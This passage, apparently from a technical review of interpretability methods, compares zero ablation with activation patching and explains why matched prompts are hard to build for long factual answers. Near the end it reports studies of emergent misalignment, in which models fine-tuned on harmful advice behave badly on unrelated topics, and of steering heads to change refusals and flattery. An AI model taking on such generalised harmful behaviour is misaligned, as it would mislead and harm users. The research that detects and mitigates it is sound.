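*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes zero ablation, and its results depend heavily on what the zeros replace. In models with 410 million parameters or more, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when zeros replaced the whole output of components outside them. When zeros replaced individual connections, accuracy fell to at most 0.5%. Using averages instead of zeros left circuits with 14–68% accuracy on the inputs used to find them, across all model sizes. Circuits can't be meaningfully compared when accuracy is close to zero, so an effect's disappearance under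 zeros is weaker evidence than its disappearance under averages.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly determines what task a circuit has to perform. For IOI, it determines whether the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name.

### What zeros remove and averages keep

An appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies the attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, gives a simple way to see where the disagreement comes from. It splits a head's output at a given position into two parts:

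output on prompt x = average output + deviation on x

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average on a given prompt, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Counterfactual patching keeps the average and replaces the deviation with the one from the partner prompt. If zeroing a head has a large effect and mean ablation has none, the effect must come from losing the average. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of heads completely. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on those heads in that sense.

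A small experiment that a hobbyist posted on a forum in 2026 shows how much the result can depend on what replaces a component's output. The hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. This tool describes the layer's activations as a handful of active "features" out of thousands. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head's output reduced this feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head was driving it, but replacing the output with its average increased the activation by 7%.

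The post concludes that zero ablation created a false link by pushing the model off-distribution. That may be right, but the averages used for mean ablation came from the same repeated sequences that activate the feature. If the head's output encodes repetition in all of those sequences, its average may retain some of that information, and mean ablation would then miss a head that does drive the feature. Using averages over ordinary text, or activations from sequences without repeats, could separate the two explanations. The result covers only one layer of one model. In the same experiment, ablating a different head reduced a second feature by about 30% under both methods, so they don't always disagree.

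### Removing one task's components

Precision can also mean that removing a behaviour's components harms that behaviour more than it harms others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this specificity in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

The researchers used matched prompts to find the components and zeros to remove them. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated from gradients how much each component would matter if they patched it from a partner prompt. They did this with two estimation methods, called EAP-IG and RelP. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, and counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it made the list for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy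 on 200 new examples. The specificity gap for a task is

drop in accuracy without its own circuit − average drop without another task's circuit

A repeat of the experiment used averages over the partner prompts instead of zeros. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over tasks and models.

| Parts removed | Found with | Gap with zeros | Gap with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
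| Attention heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, removing the heads and layers found for addition, for example, hurt addition hardly more than removing those found for another task. Using averages instead of zeros widened this gap in every case, so zeros do hide some of it, but only 0.9 to 6.7 points. With zeros, switching from heads and layers to neurons widened the gap by 21 to 29 points. The size of the parts therefore made much more difference here than the choice between zeros and averages.

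The components in the circuits help explain the small gaps. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and on every task EAP-IG's list for a single example included, on average, 20 to 24 of them. A model without nearly all its MLP layers is unlikely to do anything well, so EAP-IG's near-zero gap in this model was almost inevitable. RelP chose more varied components, and its average gap of 5.4 points combines gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models with gaps of about zero in the other three models.

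Heads and layers that appeared in only one task's circuit usually weren't specific to that task either. The researchers compared pairs of tasks, using only components selected for every example, and removed the ones that the two circuits didn't share. For most tasks, removing a task's exclusive components hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

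Neuron circuits have an advantage in this comparison because they are a much smaller share of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit had 2,242 of the 239,616 neurons, or just under 1%, while the component lists included 10% of the heads and layers. But small size alone doesn't explain the gaps. Removing a task's neurons lowered accuracy on that task more than removing the same number of random neurons did, and the difference averaged about half of the model's original accuracy.

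The greater specificity also came with less consistency across examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for one example belonged to the task's shared circuit, compared with 78–89% of heads and layers. For IOI, zeroing the shared neurons didn't affect accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features selecting the name differ from one example to the next.

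The study doesn't compare zeros with counterfactual patching at the removal stage. The researchers mention replacing each activation with the one from its partner prompt, but report results only for zeros and averages. Patching might give larger gaps even for whole layers, because it would preserve the general work a layer does on both prompts. But the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks overlap so heavily that patching one task's circuit would often mean patching most of another's.

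### Finding neurons without a partner prompt

If smaller parts are more specific, a researcher without matched prompts might still find them by comparing each neuron with zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried both approaches on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. With the RelP method, a neuron's importance is

with pairs: (activation on x − activation on x′) × slope

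without pairs: activation on x × slope

where x′ is the counterfactual prompt and the slope is an estimate of how fast the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. The second formula treats zero as the alternative, but it never runs the model with the neuron at zero. The ranking therefore avoids the off-distribution states that real zeroing can cause, although it still assumes that zero is a sensible baseline.

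With pairs, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between the singular and plural verb almost perfectly. Without pairs, Arora and colleagues again found that neurons gave much smaller circuits than whole-layer outputs of the same kind, and that RelP needed fewer neurons than an older method. But they still scored every circuit by the logit difference between the two verb forms, so their test still used the contrast they had removed from the search.

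The researchers also dropped the rival answer in a study of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", ranking neurons by their contribution to the five highest logits combined. They found 257 important neurons for this question, picked 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital city. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state, and scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A search without matched prompts can therefore find quite specific parts, at least for a one-word answer. The study is weaker evidence of how reliably the search does so, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and selected the strength of each intervention separately.

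## Why matched prompts are hard to build for long answers

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to produce a single word, such as a name or a verb. Chatbot users often ask questions that take a paragraph of several facts to answer, such as "When did the First Punic War begin, how long did it last, when did it end, which battle decided it, and what territory did Carthage give up?" Zero ablation works on this question as it stands, but patching needs a second, matched prompt, and a good one is hard to write.

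### What a usable pair must satisfy

Patching experiments on short answers generally rely on six conditions.

1. The two prompts have the same number of tokens.
2. They have the same words at nearly every position.
3. They differ in only one property that matters to the task.
4. The counterfactual prompt has a known answer, which serves as the rival in the logit difference.
5. The model answers both prompts correctly.
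6. The two answers can be compared at a single token position.

Two sentences can have the same number of tokens and still not line up, for instance if a long word comes early in one and late in the other. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) patched between sentences that call for "is" and sentences that call for "are". They required every word to begin at the same token position in both, because "equal total length alone is insufficient".

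The model has to answer both prompts correctly. Otherwise, its activations on the counterfactual prompt may not contain the rival answer, in which case patching can't insert it. To compare answers at one position, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps only facts whose right and rival answers are each a single token. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the rival is "Milan".

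A pair of short prompts about the Punic Wars can meet all six conditions. "The First Punic War ended in" and "The Second Punic War ended in" differ by one common word, and the answers are 241 and 201 BCE. If a model encodes three-digit numbers as single tokens, as some do, and completes both prompts correctly, a researcher can patch between them and compare the logits of "241" and "201".

### Five facts change at once

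The long question can be matched in the same way, by replacing "First" with "Second". The two questions still line up token for token, but their answers have no facts in common.

| Fact | First Punic War | Second Punic War |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 264 BCE | 218 BCE |
| Length | 23 years | 17 years |
| End | 241 BCE | 201 BCE |
| Deciding battle | Aegates Islands | Zama |
| Territory Carthage gave up | Sicily | Spain |

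Suppose patching one head makes the model write "201" for the end date. The head may carry the end date, the start date from which the model computes it, or only the information that the question is about the second war. The short prompts also differ in everything the model has learned about the two wars, but the short answer requires only one of those facts. The long answer requires all five, and the same patch can affect any of them.

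No natural question would change only the end date in the answer. There was no other war that began in 264 BCE, was decided at the Aegates Islands and made Carthage give up Sicily, but ended in a different year. Its length would also have to differ, since the start date and the length determine the end date (264 − 23 = 241). A researcher could write a false end date into the prompt, but the model could then copy that date instead of recalling the real one. In a short prompt, a researcher can also keep the war and change "ended" to "began", as Heimersheim and Nanda did with "city" and "country", but that doesn't work here because the start date is already part of the long question.

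Even in artificial tasks, changing one thing can take several edits. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models that reason step by step from facts and rules written in single letters. They wanted a partner prompt that changed only the point at which the model stops picking premises for a step. To get one, they had to replace one rule's condition with an unseen premise and also replace both conditions of another rule. They could do this with a program because letters are interchangeable, unlike dates and battles.

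Rival answers are also harder to find, because many facts in long answers are not names or dates. "Zama" is a reasonable rival to "Aegates Islands", but a definition has no obvious rival. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, built a data set of 600 long questions that each ask for five facts. They class 1,929 of the 3,000 facts, or 64%, as definitions, properties, equations, concepts and the like. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes ordinary patching as not well defined when there may be no correct label, and uses a different kind of baseline for free-form text.

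The model must also know both topics. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that they got the fifth fact requested in a long question right only about 30% of the time. If success on the two topics were independent, a model would get both right for about 9% of pairs. Models should do better on topics as well known as the Punic Wars, but we would learn little about how they handle obscure topics from a data set limited to well-known ones.

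### Generated texts drift apart

The two questions line up token by token, but their answers soon diverge. One might begin "The First Punic War began in 264 BCE, when Rome sent troops to Messana", and the other "The Second Punic War began in 218 BCE, after Hannibal captured Saguntum". The wording differs after the date, so the fortieth token of one answer may belong to the end date while the fortieth token of the other belongs to a general's name. Patching by position then no longer makes sense.

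Answers can diverge even when the prompt stays the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model always took its highest-scoring token, so the texts should have been identical, but tiny differences in rounding produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Software that removed the rounding differences made all 1,000 texts identical, so a researcher can avoid this kind of divergence, but two prompts about different wars will produce different texts on any software.

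The Feynman texts also show that a model can state one fact in more than one way. It might give the end of the First Punic War as "in 241 BCE", "264–241 BCE", or "after 23 years, in 241 BCE", and it might mention the war's end before or after the battle. Suppose that after "The war ended" the model gives "in" a probability of 70% and "after" 20%, and that a patch swaps these probabilities. A score based on the probability of "in" would fall sharply even though the model still gives the right date.

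Ignoring positions and adding up a component's effects over the whole text loses information. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that a connection that helps at one position and harms at another can have a total near zero, while one with small effects at many positions can have a high total. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they ranked connections with and without letting positive and negative effects cancel. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. They call perfect alignment across examples impractical for most data sets, and instead group tokens by their role in the sentence.

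### Fixed texts and the clues they contain

Researchers can restore alignment by writing the answers in advance. They then use teacher forcing, in which they feed the model the fixed text instead of letting it generate its own, and record the probability it gives to each next token. Nguyen and colleagues used prepared outputs of the same length for the clean and counterfactual runs, so that the two tokens they wanted to compare fell at the same position.

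For the Punic Wars, the fixed texts might be "The First Punic War began in 264 BCE, lasted 23 years and ended in" and the same sentence with "Second", "218" and "17". Their tokens line up, and the researcher can score the next token. But the model might never have written either sentence. The researcher can use the model's own answer from an earlier run as the clean text. The other text then has to be an edited version of that answer, because the model's own answer about the second war would be structured differently.

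Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to text they would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' written reasoning and measured the effect on the final decision. Sentences that the researchers wrote, or took from other models or other contexts, had small and unstable effects, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had larger effects. These experiments concerned decisions and changed text rather than activations, so they are only weak evidence that forced factual text could give misleading results.

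A fixed text also contains clues to the end date. By the time the model reaches that date, the sentence has already given the start date and the length, so the model can subtract to find it. The table shows how changing different parts of the sentence affects the two routes, memory and subtraction.

| Text before "and ended in" | End date from memory | End date from subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| First Punic War, began 264 BCE, lasted 23 years | 241 | 241 |
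| Second Punic War, began 218 BCE, lasted 17 years | 201 | 201 |
| Second Punic War, began 264 BCE, lasted 23 years | 201 | 241 |
| First Punic War, began 218 BCE, lasted 23 years | 241 | 195 |

With the second row as the partner, both routes lead to 201. A head that recalls the end date and a head that passes on the start date can both move the answer in the same direction, so patching doesn't distinguish them. The last two rows separate the routes, but both sentences are false. They have no correct answer, the researcher can't be sure in advance which date the model will produce, and the model is unlikely to have written either sentence.

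Clues in the text are also a problem for zero ablation, even though it doesn't need a second prompt. If the model can still subtract 23 from 264, zeroing a head that recalls "241" may change nothing. The head can then look unimportant, just as one input to an OR gate can when the other input is on.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy in long answers rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% when the four preceding facts were all right. This could be because earlier facts in the text give the model clues to later ones, but the evidence for that is weak, because a model that knows a topic well will produce runs of right answers anyway.

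### Facts that take more than one token

"The First Punic War ended in" was a convenient prompt for a model that reads "241" as one token. Many models split numbers into digits, so the right answer becomes 2, 4, 1 and the rival 2, 0, 1. At the first token, the right answer and the rival are the same, and

logit("2") − logit("2") = 0

whatever the researcher patches. A score taken there would show that no component in the model has any effect on the date. The two dates differ only in the second digit. In other cases the difference comes later still. One wrong answer that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use as an example is "264 to 241 AD", where the mistake is in the last word.

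Names cause a less obvious problem. "Aegates" usually takes several tokens, and some components may matter for the whole name while others only supply its next token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for both kinds among induction heads, which copy text from earlier in the prompt. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Their prompts contained a string of random tokens and a name or phrase of several tokens, then a line break, the same random string and the first token of the name or phrase. If the name was "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt ended with the second "w" and the model had to predict "ax". In the counterfactual prompt, they replaced everything before the line break with other random tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They then patched in each head's clean output at the position just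 before the second "w" and measured the change in the probability of "ax". At that position the model is still predicting "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later probably carries information about more than the next token.

For a second ranking, Feucht and colleagues replaced the name with random tokens and scored the first random token. This ranking identifies heads that copy whatever token comes next. The two rankings shared few top heads, and their scores were not correlated.

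The two groups of heads also had different functions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the whole-word heads in Llama-2-7b with averages, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but could still copy nonsense. When they did the same to the next-token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 next-token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing next-token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

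A first-token score ignores a component's effect on later tokens. It can therefore undervalue or miss heads that carry the whole name "Aegates", especially if other heads are enough to produce the first token. How many it would miss is uncertain, because Feucht and colleagues' two rankings used different material as well as different tokens, and their heads copied words from the prompt, whereas a model answering a history question has to recall the answer.

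Scoring every token avoids that gap. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read numbers off bar charts, uses teacher forcing and adds up the log-probabilities of the whole answer:

score(answer) = Σ ln P(token t | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

It then subtracts the rival answer's score. The resulting score includes the second digit of "241", but also tokens that need no knowledge of history. Once the model has read "Aeg", it can probably complete the name from its spelling, so a component that helps with spelling can be mistaken for one that recalls the battle.

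### The amount of work

Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of one-line prompts about facts. They accept noise in place of a matched prompt where tokens don't align or a word has no suitable counterpart. For the 600 long questions, a researcher who wanted to isolate each fact would need 3,000 contrasts, more than 20 times the number of pairs Zhang and Nanda used. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues give this work as a reason for using zero ablation. Li and Janson also note that deciding what a partner prompt should hide is a subjective choice that differs from task to task.

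Existing collections of matched sentences don't always provide usable prompts for patching. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models distinguish living from non-living things. BLiMP, a well-known collection of grammatical contrasts, has pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". These sentences differ only in the last word, which is the word the model should predict. Without that word the two prompts are identical, so patching activations from one into the other would change nothing.

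### Letting language models write the pairs

Language models can now draft many prompts with little human effort, which is the strongest reply to the complaint about labour. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to write their questions from Wikipedia articles. They checked all 3,600 by hand and found faults in 77 (2.1%). The rate was 1.8% for short questions and 4% for long ones. These were single questions, though, and a matched pair has to pass more checks.

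Punzo and colleagues report how many of their matched pairs survived each check. They had GPT-5.4 draft sets of nouns and verbs, inspected the sets by hand, and put the words into the template "The [noun] was [verb] by the". One pair was "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by a thing. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each sentence was plausible. The noun and the verb each had to be a single token in all four models under study. Finally, the model being studied had to assign more probability to people after the first sentence and to things after the second.

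| Stage | Pairs left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 20,000 | 100% |
| Both sentences plausible | 16,305 | 82% |
| Tokens aligned in all four models | 9,532 | 48% |
| Model responds correctly to both | 4,300 to 4,734, depending on the model | 22–24% |

If partners for the 3,000 facts survived at the same rate, a language model would have to draft about 13,000 to 14,000 of them. That is feasible, but the rate would probably be lower for long answers. Punzo and colleagues' prompts were one short sentence with two slots, and they required only a general preference between people and things. Factual recall is harder. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly completed only 64 of 200 prompts from a common set of facts, although this is a lower bound on how many of the facts it could recall.

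Other counts are lower, even for single sentences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues generated 1,984 pairs from their own list of nouns, and 337 (17%) passed the first round of checks, which was unusually strict because a sparse autoencoder also had to reproduce the model's activations closely. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), requiring exactly equal token counts left 20.7% of pairs. *FreqBLiMP* matched sentences containing common words with sentences containing rare ones, which is harder than matching a prompt with its partner, but the names in historical questions are often rare words too.

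Automatic checks of meaning could let poor pairs through and remove difficult but valid ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared three language models' verdicts with human judgments on pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. The models flagged few of the pairs that people rejected, and the pairs they did flag tended to be ones that other language models find hard. People sometimes reject a pair because of dialect or taste, so not every pair the models missed was faulty.

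Losing pairs is also a bigger problem when they can't be replaced. Punzo and colleagues could discard three-quarters of their pairs because they could use any noun and verb. A researcher studying the end date of the First Punic War needs a second prompt to pair with that fact, and drafting thousands of candidates doesn't help if none of them fits. A language model can quickly suggest other wars with well-known dates and check how their names split into tokens, but it can't find a real war that differs from this one only in its end date.

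## Ways to patch long outputs, and what they have found

Researchers have patched long outputs by dropping one or more of the conditions that make short prompts easy to compare. Some reduce the answer to a single token, some compare whole responses, and some use a second model instead of a second prompt. Others use patching only to choose components, then zero them while the model generates text freely.

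### Reducing the answer to one token

A researcher can avoid most of the difficulties by making the model choose from a short list. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Matching Object or Relation?* with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the model two sample pictures that shared a pattern, such as small–large–small, and gave both the same made-up name. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures should also have that name. One had the same pattern in new shapes, and the other reused the samples' shapes in a different pattern. The prompt asked for an answer beginning "Final answer: Image", so that the next token would be "A" or "B".

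In the counterfactual prompt, the picture with the matching pattern came second instead of first. Minegishi and colleagues patched each attention head of Gemma-4-26B at the last position and measured the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". A few heads accounted for nearly all the effect. The strongest, close to the end of the model, changed the difference by about 1.

A researcher could ask whether the First Punic War ended in (A) 241 or (B) 201 BCE, and swap the two options to get a counterfactual prompt. But the model then has to recognise a date, which may involve different components from recalling one, and patching will also pick up any head that only carries the letter of the chosen option. The five facts also become five separate questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the model recalls a fact in the middle of a paragraph.

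Another option is to record only whether the model's answer changes, which doesn't require choosing a rival answer in advance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict such outcomes in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They patched between prompts like "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" in Llama-3.1-8B. To get enough cases in which the answer changed, they divided the layers into four blocks and patched a whole block at a time, using the average of its counterfactual activations. The results are easy to read, but they locate an effect only to within a quarter of the model's layers.

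Nguyen and colleagues kept the long text and measured one token at a time. Their models wrote step-by-step deductions from facts and rules.

1. They fed correct deductions to four models and looked for tokens that the models found hard to predict. Most of these tokens made one of three decisions: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply.
2. For each kind of decision, a program wrote pairs of problems whose deductions had the same length but called for different tokens at that point.
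3. They forced the model through the prepared deductions and patched each attention head at the position just before the decision, by both noising and denoising.

For each decision, patching the clean activations of about 3% of the heads into the counterfactual run restored most of the model's behaviour, and patching their counterfactual activations into the clean run removed most of it. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out.

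Nguyen and colleagues then disabled the selected heads and ran the models on two established tests of deduction. Accuracy fell sharply, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote deductions in the right format, but the logic was wrong. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell less but still noticeably, so the heads also contribute to tasks other than deduction.

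This method comes closest to what we would need to study the Punic Wars answer, because it gives separate results for separate decisions in one text. It works because a program can change one premise and keep everything else consistent. It also relies on the prompt containing every fact, so a similar test with an invented war would show how the model copies facts, not how it recalls them.

### Comparing whole responses

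Reward models, which score replies, come with pairs of long texts. The model reads a prompt and a reply and computes

reward = w · h + b

where h is the vector at the last token after the final layer, and w and b are fixed by training. Nadaf's library swaps the activations of an attention or MLP layer between the preferred and the rejected reply and measures how much the reward changes. The score is a single number for the whole text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a rival token or a position at which to compare answers.

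The two texts start with the same prompt, and swapping activations there changes nothing, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Any effect has to come from the replies, whose tokens don't line up and which usually differ in many ways at once, so the method doesn't control what differs between the texts. The library can at least flag patches that put the model in an unusual internal state.

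Nadaf compared patching with a measure that needs less computation: how much each layer's output adds directly to the reward. In two reward models with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlations between the two measures averaged −0.256 and −0.027. Researchers therefore can't use a layer's direct contribution instead of patching to measure its importance.

The reward covers the whole reply, so it can't show which of five facts a layer affects. A pair of replies that differed only in the end date would isolate that fact, but ordinary preference data contains few such pairs.

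Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, built a set of inputs with contrasting long responses, such as verse and prose, and measured how strongly each attention head carried the contrast. They then steered the highest-ranked heads by pushing their outputs towards the desired behaviour while the model wrote. They did this for refusing requests, reducing flattery and writing verse, in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. An attempt counted as a success only if language-model judges gave the text full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

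They also ranked the heads by zeroing them, which makes this a direct comparison of the two methods on long responses.

| How they ranked the heads | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Patching | 0.40 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.40 |
| Probes that detect the behaviour in a head's output | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Zeroing | 0.26 |

The averages cover three ways of steering, ten strengths and twelve numbers of heads, so a ranking scores higher if it puts useful heads near the top. In tests of making a Qwen model refuse, steering 5% of the heads gave a best success rate of 90% for heads chosen by patching, 68% for random heads and 30% for heads chosen by zeroing. With 10% of the heads, the best rates were 88% for patching, 94% for random heads and 90% for zeroing, so how the heads were chosen made little difference. Zeroing did better than patching in a few cases. In the verse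 tests on the same model, for example, one way of steering succeeded 36% of the time with heads chosen by zeroing and 28% with heads chosen by patching.

The test favours patching in one respect, because steering works on heads whose outputs differ between the two behaviours, and patching is designed to find those heads. A head that the model needs for both verse and prose could rank high under zeroing and still be useless for steering. The study is therefore good evidence that patching is better for controlling long responses, but weaker evidence that zeroing misidentifies the heads the model depends on. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that steering every head at once worked just as well for some models and tasks.

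Verse affects nearly every line of a response, but a date takes up only a few tokens, so a score averaged over the whole response can obscure a patch's effect on the date. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of vision-language models, feeds the model a fixed answer and scores each patch by the average log-probability per token. Suppose an answer about the First Punic War has 60 tokens, and a patch lowers the log-probability of the end date by 3 in total and affects nothing else. The average falls by 0.05, but a patch that makes every token slightly less likely, perhaps by changing the style, could produce the same figure. To study the end date, the researcher would have to score only its tokens.

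Images can be easier to match than texts. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* used editing software to remove one object from each picture and fill in the background, then patched heads from the original picture into a run on the edited one. It did this for two tasks, locating the object and judging its spatial relation to something else. In each of the three models, only two or three heads were in the top ten for both tasks. Patching can therefore separate two kinds of information about the same input, but the facts in a paragraph depend on each other more closely than these two tasks do.

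### Holding the response fixed

A model usually writes different responses to two different prompts, and the responses soon stop lining up. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* by running the model on the same response after each prompt. They asked models to judge whether the writer of a true story was in the wrong, and studied what happened when the user first suggested that the writer was.

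1. They wrote two versions of each prompt, with and without the suggestion, and let the model respond to both.
2. They ran each response, word for word, under both prompts and recorded the probabilities of the next token at every position.
3. They swapped activations between the two runs at selected positions, which they matched by their place in the response.
4. They measured how far the probabilities moved towards those under the other prompt.

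The score for the last step is

recovery = 1 − (KL divergence after patching ÷ KL divergence before patching)

where both divergences are measured from the probabilities under the other prompt and averaged over the response. If the average divergence falls from 0.50 to 0.40, for example, recovery is 20%.

To choose which positions to patch, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the model's internal state so that the model behaved as if it had received the other prompt. The edits that mattered most were often at the words of the question and at "filler" tokens such as line breaks, indents and punctuation. Patching the original model at both kinds of position recovered 16.2% of the change in Gemma-4-E4B and 19.3% in a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions did.

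The suggestion had an effect that readers of the responses could easily have missed. It lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% in the DeepSeek model. But when Im and colleagues searched 500 responses from each model for explicit mentions of the suggestion, they found 4 in Gemma's and 113 in DeepSeek's. (They may have missed some, because they searched by keyword.)

More than 80% of the change remained unexplained. One likely reason is that the suggestion stays in the prompt, where later layers can still use it, and many other positions already contain information from it. The experiment also locates positions in the text, but doesn't identify which heads or MLP layers are responsible. Im and colleagues tested only one kind of suggestion on one kind of question.

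This approach no longer requires prompts of equal length, and it uses text that the model itself wrote under one of the two prompts. It also gives a separate measurement at every token, so a researcher could look only at the tokens of the end date. Deciding what to change in the prompt is difficult, however. Adding "I think the war ended in 238 BCE" would show how a hint influences the date the model gives, not how the model remembers it. Changing "First" to "Second" in the question would still change all five facts, and the fixed response would still contain text identifying the war as the first.

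A researcher who can score each fact separately can also compare which connections matter for each one. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* makes this kind of comparison for addition. It patched between problems whose numbers had the same lengths, ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2b by importance for each of 64 combinations of lengths, and compared the rankings. Problems that put the longer number first fell into a different group from those that put it second, although the order doesn't change the sum. The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two groups. A similar comparison could show whether a model uses the same connections for the end of a war as for its deciding battle.

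### Replacing the answer with a direction

Some behaviours have no answer token to score. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three such models, all fine-tuned from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured whether a patch shifted the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful responses.

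They calculated this direction from 50 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless response:

direction = average over prompts of (mean activation on harmful response − mean activation on harmless response)

Each mean covers all the tokens of one response, so the two responses don't have to line up or have the same length.

The patching needed only one prompt, because the counterfactual activations came from another model. Haseeb and Tahir ran the original Qwen model on a prompt and replaced one head's output with that of the same head in a fine-tuned model. They then measured how far the residual stream at the prompt's last token had turned towards the harmful direction. They tested 368 heads for each fine-tuned model and kept the top five. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models.

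To test the heads on generated text, they reversed the replacement. While a fine-tuned model wrote a response, the original model read the same text, and at every step the outputs of the five selected heads in the original model replaced those in the fine-tuned model. The two models therefore always had the same tokens at the same positions. The table shows the share of responses that a language-model judge classed as misaligned but coherent.

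| Fine-tuned on | No change | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

For each model, the selected heads did better than all ten random sets matched to them in the number of heads per layer. The responses were no less coherent than before. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. The effect of the selected heads was much smaller for the medical model than for the other two.

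Haseeb and Tahir also zeroed the selected heads and measured how much higher each model's average log-probability per token was for fixed harmful responses than for harmless ones. Zeroing lowered this difference by 0.066, 0.148 and 0.110 in the three models, compared with at most 0.017 for one random set of heads. Zeroing and replacement therefore both suggest that the heads matter, but the study doesn't show which method is more precise, because they didn't use zeroing in the test on generated text.

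They took the idea of tracing a direction from *Tracing the Persona Circuit* (Qin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied how models play characters. It found that a model first gathers clues about the character, then combines them into a stable intention, and finally turns the intention into words. In long conversations, models often drift back to the style of a generic assistant because the character signal is too weak to overcome that style. Strengthening the signal made the character more consistent and largely preserved the model's ability to reason.

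A character or a harmful tendency can affect a whole response, so averaging over all its tokens makes sense. A direction for one fact is harder to define. Averaging over responses about the two Punic Wars would mix the dates, the battles and the territories. To get a direction for the end date alone, the researcher would again need responses that differ only in that date. Haseeb and Tahir also measured the direction at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A general tendency may already be present there, but a model may not recall the fifth fact until it has written the first four. They also warn that their direction may reflect differences in content or style between the responses.

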